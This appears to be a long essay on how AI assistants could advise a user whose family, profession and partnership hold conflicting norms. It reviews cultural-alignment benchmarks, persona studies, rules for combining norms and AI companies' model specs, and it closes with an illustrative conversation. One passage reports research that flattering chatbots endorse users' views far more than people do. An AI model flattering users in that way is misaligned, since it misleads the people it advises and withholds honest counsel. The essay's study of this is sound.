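The study's quality rules affect the gap between the two answers. An annotator fails if more than 80 per cent of their answers are highly similar from both points of view. The rule presumably exists to catch people who write the same thing twice, but it would also catch someone who honestly agrees with her community almost all the time. Reviewers must also judge the community answers as a cultural expert would. Widely accepted views pass, views that exist in an identifiable group are tolerable, and views held by only a very small minority fail. The aunts' view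 of Ama's partner would probably pass. Whether a dissenting cousin's view passed would depend on the reviewer's guess about how many relatives agreed with the cousin. Lugones's "thick" members, who know that they differ from the group's picture of itself, might fail if the reviewer did not know that such members existed.

Participants also ranked the values behind each answer, from a list that included "supporting each other through hard times" and "taking responsibility for one's actions". Ama could rank mutual support first and still not know what to do, since the widow in Kumasi and the partner in Leeds may both need her support. Her dilemma is mostly about the people to whom she owes something, and a ranking of values leaves them out.

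Participants could answer a question only after rating it at least 4 out of 5 on three scales: its importance in the culture, how far the culture's answer would differ from other cultures' answers, and how realistic it was. This filter suits a study of cultural difference, but it favours questions on which cultures seem to diverge and drops those on which they agree. The data are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often two memberships clash in ordinary life.

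Some of the findings weaken the case for a single community profile. On one of the standard questionnaires, Yao and colleagues found that the gap between demographic groups within a culture (0.306) was nearly as large as the gap between cultures (0.354). A participant's general value profile from the questionnaires predicted which of two values she would put first in a concrete situation about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Priorities also varied by topic, with conformity ranked above self-direction on questions of law and rights but well below it on personal life choices. A funeral that involves money, family rank and a partner could fall under either topic.

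Yao and colleagues think that community data can supply a starting guess when an assistant knows little about a user. In their view, the assistant should revise that guess as she says more, and the data should not override the values she expresses. They do not hold that a community's norms determine what is right for its members. On this view, several memberships cause much less difficulty, because an assistant can hold several starting guesses at once.

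### Models that imitate a community

Asking people is expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to answer as a member of a culture would. Yao and colleagues compared such answers with those of their participants. Telling a model which culture to imitate, or adding an age and a gender, brought its answers closer to the participants', but a random subset of participants still matched the full sample more closely. The model's answers also varied less between demographic profiles than those of real subgroups did.

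In nearly every culture, the imitations came closer to what participants believed their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. The study included no African culture, but if the pattern holds there, a model answering as an Akan person would give Ama something like the aunts' version. She could easily mistake it for the view of Akan people in general, many of whom may privately disagree.

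In Singapore, the models imitated Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than members of smaller groups such as Eurasians, whom the country recognises as a community of mixed European and Asian descent. Part of this gap may come from sample size and not from the models, because small groups give noisy estimates, which increases the measured distance between the imitations and the participants.

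### A forum as a community

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, define communities by what people do online, which avoids screening. Their communities are 6,919 subreddits, the topic forums on the website Reddit. A language model summarised each forum's 50 most popular posts as a profile of its values, and described the style of its discussions from the top comments. Lin and Wei then tested 17 models. In one task, a model read a forum's profile and picked which of about four replies its users would like best. In another, it had to identify the forum from the way votes had split.

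The benchmark contains no records of individual people. Lin and Wei worked from posts, comments and vote totals, and had to estimate the numbers of upvotes and downvotes because Reddit publishes only the difference. Someone who writes in forums for nurses, for Ghanaians abroad and for lesbians would contribute to three separate averages, with nothing to connect them.

Belonging to a forum also involves much less than belonging to a lineage. Anyone with an account can usually vote in a public forum, and people leave by not coming back. A nursing forum mixes people from many countries and hospitals, so its profile describes how nurses talk on Reddit and is weak evidence of what Ama's ward expects when she asks for leave.

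The models picked the favourite reply only 30 to 40 per cent of the time, when guessing among four would give 25. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, identified the right forum 84 per cent of the time, but it kept 92 per cent of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the voting figures, so it was mostly recognising topics and phrasing. Newer models may well do better. Accuracy also fell as forums got smaller, which is a problem for anyone whose combination of memberships is rare.

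Lin and Wei do consider people with several memberships in a later experiment, using answers to sociological surveys. They describe an individual as an intersection of community identities. They had a model predict a respondent's answers, first from one attribute, such as her religion or social status, and then from her combined profile. Predictions from the combined profile were usually more accurate than those from any single attribute, and the most useful attribute varied by topic. Religion helped most on citizenship, for example, and status on the role of government. The model's answer from the combined profile matched its answer from a given single attribute less than half the time.

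Lin and Wei call this synergy, and interpret the low agreement as a sign that a person forms her own stance among conflicting influences. The result supports a weaker claim, because more information normally improves a prediction even when each attribute contributes separately. To show that memberships interact, as race and sex did at the simplified car plant, they would need to compare the effect of the combined profile with the sum of the separate effects. The low agreement could also come from error, since two predictions that are often wrong will often differ. And the predictions are a model's guesses at survey answers, not the respondent's own stance.

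Still, the experiment is evidence against designing an assistant to record only one community per user. If the most informative membership differs between questions about citizenship and questions about government spending, a fixed choice will be wrong for some questions, even when the aim is only to predict what a person thinks.

### Ten models and one opinion

People in a community disagree, and someone who belongs to several often disagrees with each of them about something. A model that overstates agreement within a group will make her look more unusual than she is. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) measured this with cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s to infer a group's shared beliefs without knowing the correct answers in advance.

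The method first measures how closely each pair of respondents' answers match. A standard calculation then breaks the table of matches into separate patterns of agreement, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. If there are N respondents and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, the main pattern explains λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N) of the variance. A high share means that most people hold much the same beliefs. Each respondent also gets a "competence" score for how closely her answers follow the main pattern, and the group's consensus answer is an average weighted by competence.

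Suppose three people rate something 8, 8 and 2 out of ten, and their competence scores are 1, 1 and 0.25. The plain average is 6, but the weighted average is 16.5 / 2.25, or about 7.3. The third person's rating counts for less because she disagrees with the other two. This weighting makes sense for facts that some members know better than others, such as which plants are edible. It is a dubious way to treat a disagreement about who may come to a funeral, because someone with a low competence score may know the rule and reject it.

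Pothugunta and Lalor applied the method to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, in ten countries and twelve subject areas. They also told ten models to answer as people from each country, using six versions of the prompt. Five of the countries have little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five have a lot (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). The models agreed with one another more than the people did in 10 of the 12 areas in the diverse countries, and in 8 of the 12 in the others.

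Models that agreed with each other did not always agree with the population. On religious values in the diverse countries, the models' consensus matched the human consensus on every question, but the models agreed with each other more than people did. On attitudes to science and technology in the same countries, the models again agreed with each other more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on only 36 per cent of questions. On happiness and wellbeing, the models agreed with each other less than people did, especially in the less diverse countries.

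If a Malaysian user finds that a model's picture of Malaysian opinion leaves her out, asking another model may give her less of a second opinion than asking another Malaysian would.

Some of the extra agreement probably comes from the study's design. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and models from the same family tend to answer alike. The study also compares 60 sets of model answers with the answers of more than a thousand people in a typical country, and a smaller sample raises the share of the variation that the main pattern explains. If everybody answered ten questions at random, that share would be about a fifth among 60 respondents and about an eighth among 1,000. This difference of about 7 percentage points is as large as several of the gaps that Pothugunta and Lalor report, though random answering is the extreme case and real answers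 would produce a smaller distortion. The largest gaps, such as 23 points on perceptions of corruption in the diverse countries, are too big for this to explain.

The study calls countries "multi-culture" when they contain several ethnic groups. It doesn't identify people who belong to two of these groups, so an answer from a Malaysian with one Chinese and one Malay parent would count only as Malaysian.

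### People who don't fit the stereotype

Several of Ama's traits rarely occur together. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested how models handle such people. They used "incongruous personas", descriptions in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who wants more military spending. Many people fit such descriptions. In a Pew Research Center survey, 44.5 per cent of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

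Each persona combined a group (liberal or conservative, Black or white, male or female) with an opinion that Pew respondents from that group held either more or less often than others. Seven models were asked to write statements that such a person would agree with, and they produced 105,000. GPT-4, a stronger model, classified each statement by whether it supported the opinion in the prompt, and its classifications closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200. The table shows the percentage of statements that supported the opinion, averaged over the seven models.

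| Subject | Opinion only | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The three gaps between typical and unusual personas average 9.7 percentage points. Compared with giving the persona no group, naming a group that fits the opinion hardly changes the result, while naming one that doesn't fit pulls the model away from an opinion the prompt states outright. When models failed, they often wrote what a typical member of the group would say.

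These results are dated, since the researchers tested GPT-3.5 and six versions of Meta's Llama 2 and collected the data in February 2024. Even then, GPT-3.5 showed almost no gap on race and none on gender, though it scored 100 per cent on typical political personas and 83.5 per cent on unusual ones. It was reliable but less varied, and its statements for any one persona resembled each other far more than those of the other models.

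Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, studied the same problem in newer but small models (Llama 3.1 and Mistral 3 with 8 billion parameters each, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion). They gave each model a real Pew respondent's background and had it predict that person's answers to multiple-choice questions. In 61 per cent of their 9,106 cases, the respondent's answer differed from the most common one in their group, which the paper counted as unusual.

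Before any special training, the gap was small. Llama got 28.6 per cent of typical cases right and 28.4 per cent of unusual ones, compared with 29.3 and 27.8 for Qwen and 28.5 and 26.8 for Mistral. This isn't evidence that the models were unbiased, because they didn't predict even typical people well enough for stereotypes to create a large gap. All three scored exactly 13.8 per cent on politics, which suggests that they gave much the same answer whoever the respondent was.

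Chu and colleagues then trained extra components to keep a persona steady through a conversation. Qwen rose to 39.8 per cent on typical respondents and 36.5 on unusual ones, and Mistral to 40.6 and 38.2. Prediction improved for both groups but more for typical respondents, so the gap widened from 1.5 points to 3.3 for Qwen and from 1.7 to 2.4 for Mistral.

The two experiments measure different failures. In Liu and colleagues' task, the model is given the opinion but fails to express it, whereas in Chu and colleagues' task it has to infer the opinion. Neither persona belongs to two communities, since a view on military spending is not a membership by Appiah's test. In both tasks the model speaks as the person or predicts her opinions, but does not advise her.

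An assistant that advises someone sometimes also has to imitate her, as when Ama asks it to draft a message to her aunts. Even if she clearly tells it to say that she is bringing her partner, a model with the weakness that Liu and colleagues found might write a dutiful niece's apology for coming alone. Ama would probably notice the change, but someone writing in her second language, late at night, to relatives she is afraid of might miss it.

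### Models that respond to the user

In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Ananya Malik and colleagues (2025) varied the user rather than the character the model plays. They built 315 user profiles from combinations of age, culture and gender, and measured how well four models recognised and responded to the users' feelings. Single attributes changed the models' empathy, but adding several at once could weaken or even reverse the effect of one attribute.

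This is better evidence of interaction than Lin and Wei's, because a reversal can't come from just knowing more about the user. It also matters for audits, because a model could pass separate checks on its treatment of women, older people and Ghanaians and still respond oddly to an older Ghanaian woman. The separate tests for race and sex at General Motors had the same problem. But empathy is only part of good advice, since a model could be equally warm to every user and still tell Ama that a good niece pays.

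PACT, a test from 2026, is closer to Ama's situation because it makes models weigh a cultural norm against a preference the user has stated. Country shifted the models' answers by 7.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for age and 0.7 per cent for gender. Some shift is appropriate, since good advice about a wedding gift may differ between Accra and Oslo. The figures measure how far the answers move, not whether they should, but they suggest that getting a user's country right matters more than getting their age or gender right. Country is also the most ambiguous of the three for an emigrant like Ama, because "Ghana" and "United Kingdom" are both true of her.

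Treating a conflict between two memberships as a conflict between a norm and a preference would prejudge Ama's case. If the assistant takes the lineage as her community, it treats the aunts' request as the norm and her wish to bring her partner as a preference, although she has obligations to her partner too. A model can score well on weighing norms against preferences and still mistake one of Ama's obligations for a preference.

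### Testing the advice itself

A direct test could use dilemmas like Ama's, keeping the facts and the four options fixed and changing only which of her memberships the prompt names and in what order. With three memberships, a prompt can name one of them (3 ways), two in either order (6 ways) or all three in any order (6 ways), which makes 15 prompts for each dilemma. Varying the order would control for order effects, which is also why Liu and colleagues varied the order of group and opinion in their personas. Repeating each prompt many times would help separate a consistent pattern from chance.

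If the advice changed with the order in which the user listed her memberships, the one she mentioned first or last would be governing it. If the advice for all three memberships nearly always matched the advice for "Akan" alone, the lineage would be governing it, whatever else she said about herself. A model given all three might also recommend something new, such as the gathering in Leeds with her partner as joint host. Researchers would need people to judge whether the idea was good, and a judge from the lineage could mark it down for a feature that a judge from the couple liked.

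## How could an assistant advise someone whose communities disagree?

Even if better data and models let an assistant know exactly what each of Ama's communities accepts, it would still have to turn three sets of norms into one piece of advice. Her lineage accepts A (pay the large share and travel alone) and B (pay the large share and stay at work). Her profession accepts B and C (pay nothing and stay at work). Her partnership accepts C and D (travel with her partner and give a small sum).

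### Rules for combining norms

A designer could program any of several simple rules, and they give different results:

| Rule | Result for Ama |
|---|---|
| Keep only what every community accepts | Nothing is left |
| Keep whatever at least one community accepts | A, B, C and D are all left |
| Choose what most communities accept | B and C tie, with two acceptances each |
| Take the communities in order: lineage, profession, partnership | B |
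| Take the communities in order: partnership, profession, lineage | C |

If the assistant recommends only options that all of Ama's communities accept, it doesn't help her, because she will do something about the funeral even if no option has everyone's approval. If it is allowed to suggest any option that at least one community accepts, it can recommend anything on her list and claim a community's backing for it.

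Counting the communities that accept each option ends in a tie, which a designer could break by accident when listing another community. Suppose Ama still belongs to the family's church in Kumasi, and the church sides with her aunts. Listing it as a fourth community gives B three acceptances and leaves C with two. But if the aunts run the church's women's group, their view is counted twice.

The assistant starts with the options that the top community accepts. It then goes through the other communities in order and removes the options each one rejects, skipping any community that rejects everything left. With the lineage on top, A and B remain. The assistant removes A because the profession rejects it, then skips the partnership, which rejects B, the only option left.

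An assistant can rank the three communities in six orders. Three of these orders lead to B and three to C, depending only on whether the lineage ranks above the partnership. The profession's rank makes no difference because it accepts both B and C. Weighting the communities instead gives the same result. If the lineage, profession and partnership have weights *l*, *p* and *s*, then B scores *l* + *p* and C scores *p* + *s*, so B wins exactly when *l* is greater than *s*.

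A and D don't win under any order. Every community that accepts A also accepts B, and the profession accepts B as well, so an assistant can drop A without ranking the communities. C beats D in the same way. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, recommend a similar test for comparing language models on several objectives. They would put a model at the top unless another model does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, and they want anyone who combines the objectives into a single score to do so openly.

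But a yes-or-no answer from each community is crude. Perhaps the aunts would mind D much less than C, since Ama would at least be at the burial. Suppose each community scores its objection to each option from 0 to 10. These numbers are invented:

| Option | Lineage | Profession | Partnership | Total | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
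| D | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 6 |

B has both the smallest total and the smallest worst objection. Suppose, though, that the money is the couple's deposit for a flat, so Ama's partner objects to B at 9 instead of 4. C then has the smallest total, at 8, while D has the smallest worst objection, at 6. With that one change, the assistant would no longer recommend B, and whether it recommended C or D would depend on which of two reasonable rules the designer chose. There is also no common scale for comparing an aunt's 8 with a partner's 9, and whoever complains more loudly will tend to score higher.

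A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits what an assistant can do with rankings alone. Suppose a rule turns any set of rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking, follows the voters wherever they all agree, and orders any two options only by how the voters rank those two. Arrow proved that every such rule has a dictator, one voter whose preferences it always follows. If the voters are Ama's communities, the dictator is her governing membership. The theorem doesn't apply to counting acceptances or adding scores, because they use something other than rankings, but they have the defects just described.

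So someone has to judge how the lineage compares with the partnership, and the designs researchers have proposed differ mainly in who makes that judgment.

### Profiles that the user switches on

In *Infrastructuring Contestability*, Mayer (2025) proposes Community-Defined AI Value Pluralism, a framework in which communities write machine-readable profiles of their values, including rights and duties. A user who belongs to several communities chooses which communities' profiles are active in a given situation. A subgroup that disagrees with its community can copy the profile and change it, which Mayer calls "forking". Fixed "meta-rules", drawn from human rights, law and widely accepted ethical norms, limit what any profile can require.

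In one of his examples, the user switches on a profile from a community concerned with fair commerce, and an AI that designs web pages for this user must then make cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. In another, the user applies a "Scientific Discourse" profile to a news feed and a "Family-Friendly" profile to a group chat. These cases resemble that of Sen's woman at the consulate, because each profile is used in its own setting or adds a limit that no other profile opposes. Ama's profiles, by contrast, all apply to the same bank transfer.

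Mayer expects conflicts. When two active profiles clash, the platform applies "transparent, pre-defined conflict resolution strategies", and the interface tells the user about the clash. He doesn't specify the strategies, and every rule in the first table would fit his description. A platform with a preset order of family before household would give B to Ama, even though it had promised her control over which values guide it.

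She could switch off the lineage's profile so that the assistant stops treating her aunts' norms as instructions. But the assistant would also lose the profile's information about what relatives usually pay and who takes offence when someone doesn't. An adviser needs this information even when the lineage's view doesn't settle the question. A better switch would stop the assistant from treating a profile's norms as instructions but let it keep using the profile's facts.

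The people who write the lineage's profile will probably be those who already speak for it. Mayer lists power imbalances within communities among the risks of his framework, along with infiltration by bad actors and the effort of managing many profiles. Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that consultation often fails to correct such imbalances, because cultures take shape through continuing debate inside communities, whereas most projects that collect a community's values merge them into a single list. People who are consulted may also have little power over the result. Peter and Devlin report that about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for Anthropic's models in one project, but the company adopted only one of the principles for which the public had voted.

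Forking is Mayer's main answer, but it works better for a website than for a lineage. If Ama's cousin forks the profile, the aunts still decide who stands where at the funeral. Recording disagreement inside the profile seems more promising. It could record that the aunts accept A and B while several younger cousins also accept D, instead of listing {A, B} as the lineage's norms. D would then be acceptable to part of her lineage and to her partnership. The remaining objection would come from the ward, where a colleague might swap shifts. The assistant would have to add that the cousins may not have much influence at the funeral.

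### A model for each community

In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues connect a large general model to several smaller ones, each trained further on text from one community or perspective. The small models comment on a question, and the large one uses their comments to write the answer. A developer can add a community by adding a small model, without retraining the large one.

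How the large model should handle the comments depends on the kind of pluralism its designers want. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds, and the model would treat Ama differently under each.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Ama would see the case for paying and the case for refusing, and decide for herself. But plenty of people would agree that a niece should come alone if her family insists, so this answer would appear beside the others. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window can create false balance, and suggest showing how much support each answer has. Ama would then know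 how common the aunts' view is, but not whether she should act on it.

A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a culture or a school of thought. The definition allows several attributes but requires an answer consistent with all of them. If Ama chooses both her lineage and her partnership, none of the four options is consistent with both. Such a model is useful to someone who has already decided which membership takes precedence, or who just wants to know what her aunts are likely to say. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that overly broad attributes lead to stereotypes, and recommend that some evaluations test attributes in combination.

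A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would. Suppose that Ama's three communities count equally and that each divides its support evenly between the options it accepts. The model would recommend B and C a third of the time each, and A and D a sixth of the time each. This makes sense for simulating a survey, which is one of the model's intended uses, but Ama's advice would be chosen largely by chance, and she could get a different answer by asking again. The designer could weight the communities unequally, but that would mean ranking them.

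In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) instead propose showing several chatbot personas side by side. They think a single confident voice encourages people to accept a finished answer. Ama might read replies to the same question from personas of an elder, a ward manager and a friend of the couple. She would see where they disagree and have to compare them herself, which Ghosh and colleagues regard as an advantage.

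The elder would still be a language model's idea of an elder, and models tend to exaggerate how typical people are of their groups. The personas would usually come from a single model, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Ghosh and colleagues say that such interfaces have had little evaluation, and that researchers mostly judge pluralistic systems by automated metrics or expert ratings without studying the people who use them. I would trust the display most for rehearsal. Ama loses little by practising a phone call with a persona harsher than her aunt, as long as she doesn't mistake its judgment for her aunt's.

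### Asking the person

An assistant can also ask Ama how she sees the conflict. She may not describe it as a clash of communities. She might say that she has promised to contribute and can't afford the sum, or that she is tired of pretending to be single. These answers would lead to different advice, and no profile contains either of them.

Ama's case depends on a single comparison, so an assistant need not ask her for a complete ranking, which would be tiresome because five memberships can be ordered in 120 ways. An assistant that has worked through the rules knows that the profession's rank can't change the result, so it has no reason to ask about it. It could also avoid the word "community" and ask which she would regret more in a year, refusing the money or spending it against her partner's wishes. Someone who, like Moraga, refuses to split herself into parts can answer that without ranking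 her memberships.

If Ama says she doesn't know, the assistant can look for facts that would make the comparison unnecessary, such as whether her family would accept a smaller sum. It can't remove the burden of choosing, which is heavier for her than for a user whose family and partner get along, but it can avoid adding to it by asking only questions whose answers could change its advice.

A user who chooses which community's advice to follow can choose whichever is convenient. Ama could cite her duties as a nurse whenever her family rings, and her duties as a niece whenever the ward needs cover. Choosing an adviser doesn't end an obligation, so the assistant should still tell her whose claim she is turning down. It could also ask whether, if her mother died, she would accept a cousin sending nothing and saying that his profession came first, though she might honestly say yes.

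The assistant shouldn't treat every change of priority as an excuse. Ama might have good reasons to put her lineage first in March and her partner first in June, and an assistant that accused her of inconsistency would be enforcing the fixed ranking that Sen rejected. The assistant should be firmer with Pojman's hired killer. Under Mayer's meta-rules, no profile could authorise murder, however sincerely the user identified with it.

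Commercial pressure will push an assistant towards approving whatever the user prefers. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which agreeable chatbots endorsed people's views almost 50 per cent more than other people did, and users trusted and preferred these chatbots. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that such flattery can make people less willing to repair a quarrel. If an assistant asks Ama for her view and then just praises it, it hasn't given her advice.

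### Remembering the answer

The assistant could store Ama's priorities so that it doesn't have to ask her the same question next time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), models mathematically what happens when personal assistants remember people's values. In the model, a user currently holds values V, and the assistant keeps a record M of them. At each step the assistant updates the record to (1 − λ)M + λV, where λ is its learning speed. The assistant also pulls the user's values towards the record with strength α.

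Suppose the record gives Ama's lineage a weight of 0.8, and a quarrel then reduces its real weight in her thinking to 0.3. If λ is 0.1 and her view stays there, the record after five updates is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.6, so the assistant would still treat the lineage as twice as important to her as it is. In the full model, it would also pull her back towards her old view. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in, and find that assistants which adapt more readily reduce it.

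Their simulation assigns each user to exactly one group, so it can't represent someone whose loyalties are moving from one group to another. The lesson about stale records still applies. An assistant would do better to store what Ama said, when she said it and about which request, and to check with her before applying it to a new request.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should treat users, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI organised the new version around five values, including human agency, which is people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

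The update adds a section on context, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). When someone compares job offers, the model may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. The form of an answer should suit the user's language, culture and individual preferences. Users and developers can also ask the model to adopt a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want one based only on what it thinks they would like to hear.

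Together these rules treat how an assistant speaks to someone as a separate question from whose side it takes. It could answer Ama in Twi, an Akan language, and offer condolences in the way her family would expect, without concluding that she wants an elder's verdict. The job example is easy, however, because it involves a single stated preference and nothing that conflicts with it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If the assistant remembers both that Ama wants to do right by her uncle and that she is saving for a flat, showing her its assumptions will help her notice the conflict but won't resolve it.

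Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec also asks models to follow relevant social and professional norms. This is hard to apply to Ama because the norms of her family and of her ward are both relevant. When instructions conflict, the Spec relies on a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what developers allow. A community enters this chain only if someone brings it in. Ama can do so by asking for her elders' view. A church can do so by building a counselling app, whose users would then get the church's norms by default.

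*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to respect a user's right to decide about matters "within their own life and purview". It also tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Claude acts on behalf of the user but should also give weight to the interests of other people, which in Ama's case would include her aunts and her partner. Whether to hide her relationship is clearly within her own purview, but how to spend a couple's joint savings is at most partly so.

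The constitution warns Claude against making unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. The same caution makes sense for ethnicity, religion and sexuality. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage expressing the hope that people from many ethical traditions would find Claude "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". That is hard here, since an answer that Ama's aunts found culturally savvy might seem cowardly to her partner.

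### Guessing from a name

"Ama" is an Akan name for a girl born on a Saturday, though some neighbouring peoples use it too. An assistant that saw the name on her account could guess her background and would often be right. But names and languages mostly indicate where someone's family comes from, seldom their profession, and never whom they live with. Even accurate guesses will therefore bring up the lineage more often than the ward or the partner, and tilt the advice towards family norms before she has mentioned them.

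Refusing to guess can also go wrong, because the assistant may fall back on its makers' customs and tell her that a small bouquet is enough. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, propose that systems should not infer protected identities unless these are relevant and the user has explicitly provided them. This is a good rule for recommendations but seems too strict for questions. An assistant that learns the funeral is in Kumasi could mention that many families there expect relatives abroad to contribute, and ask whether hers does. If the guess is wrong, she can easily say so. The assistant should be stricter about sexuality, because a wrong or unwelcome guess could do serious harm if relatives saw it on the user's phone.

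### Advising and acting

An adviser can set out the reasons for B and C and leave the choice with Ama. An assistant that can use her bank account and calendar can't leave it open in the same way, because by Friday the money will either have gone to Kumasi or not. If the assistant asks for instructions, gets no reply and lets the deadline pass, Ama will have paid nothing and stayed at work. This is the same result as choosing option C, which her lineage rejects.

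Ratto and colleagues argue that systems that take actions therefore need explicit rules for conflicts and points at which a human takes over. Their example is a clinic's scheduling assistant. A patient with worsening chronic pain has an appointment in six weeks and can't afford more time off work. The assistant represents three roles, which cover medical safety, the patient's costs and the fair use of appointments. Each role makes a recommendation and responds to the others. Under a stated rule, medical risk may then take priority where there are signs of harm, the patient's burdens affect the choice among acceptable routes, and the clinic's policies limit the options. The assistant advises the patient to ask for a reassessment through the clinic's existing triage system and explains why.

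The example illustrates the rule without testing it, but the rule is plausible because a clinic has the authority to set it and nearly everyone agrees that a patient's safety matters most. No institution has that authority over Ama's family, ward and household together. Some of the scheme is still useful here. Physical danger should come first whichever community's norms apply, so an assistant should raise the legal risks before it books a couple two seats to Ghana. Ratto and colleagues also define each role partly by the limits of its authority, which profiles of whole communities tend to leave out. The aunts' authority over a funeral, for example, doesn't extend to the couple's savings.

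For smaller decisions, an assistant could act alone whenever some option is acceptable to all of the user's communities, and otherwise ask. For example, it could send a card to the widow without asking Ama about her identity. Models are unreliable about what each community accepts, so the assistant should also ask when in doubt. It can also keep several options open by holding a refundable ticket or preparing a transfer without sending it. Even these steps have effects, since a ward manager who receives a provisional request for leave learns that something is going on.

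Old instructions need particular care. Suppose Ama once told the assistant to pay her family's funeral collections, which were then £50 each. A later request for £1,500 from the savings she shares with her partner looks like another collection, but she gave the instruction before any conflict existed. The assistant should stop and check with her, and if the account is joint, her agreement alone may not be enough. According to Infobae, the new Model Spec includes guidance on authorisation and side effects, and draining a household's savings is a side effect that deserves a warning.

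Messages are even harder to reverse than payments. An assistant that writes to the aunts in Ama's name may reveal more about her household than she wants in the family's group chat, so it should show her the exact words and let her send them. It might also have to negotiate with a cousin's assistant, as this becomes more common. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but not to represent its interests. Two assistants following that rule could agree on a sum in seconds without either representing Ama's partner, unless Ama had asked hers to.

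Someone who has to approve every step soon does so without reading. Ama could instead set a few limits in advance. For example, she might allow payments to relatives of up to £100 and forbid any mention of her partner unless she has approved the wording. She would then be writing her own small profile for a task she understands, without having to say which community comes first in her life.

### A conversation with Ama

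Ama writes to an assistant on Wednesday night. Her uncle in Kumasi has died, and her family wants £1,500 by Friday and wants her to come without her partner. She asks what a good niece would do.

The assistant says it is sorry about her uncle. It points out that she has had two requests, one for money and one about her partner, and that she can answer them differently. Then it asks whether her partner has said what she wants and whether Ama could get leave.

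Ama replies that the ward can't spare her that week. Her partner doesn't mind missing the funeral but minds being a secret, especially as the cousins are bringing their husbands. The £1,500 is half of what she and her partner have saved, and her uncle paid her school fees.

The assistant says it assumes, because of the school fees, that she wants to give something, and asks her to correct it if that is wrong. Since she can't travel, it says, she mainly has to decide how much to send and what to tell her aunts. She could send the full sum if her partner agrees, a smaller sum now, or a smaller sum now and more later in the year. The assistant adds that relatives abroad are often asked for more. It says it doesn't know how her aunts would take a counter-offer, but that a cousin she trusts might know.

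She asks the assistant what it would do. It says it would send what she can afford from her own pay, out of gratitude to her uncle, and wouldn't touch the joint savings without her partner's consent. It would also tell the aunts plainly that work is keeping her in Leeds, so that nobody takes her absence as agreement to come alone next time. It explains that this is its own judgment from what she has told it, and that her aunts might well see it differently.

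Ama asks for a draft. The assistant writes four sentences that offer condolences, explain about the ward, promise £600 on Friday, and send love from Ama and her partner, both by name. It tells her that it included her partner's name because of what she told it, and that she can take the name out. Ama takes it out, rings her partner, and puts it back before she sends the message.
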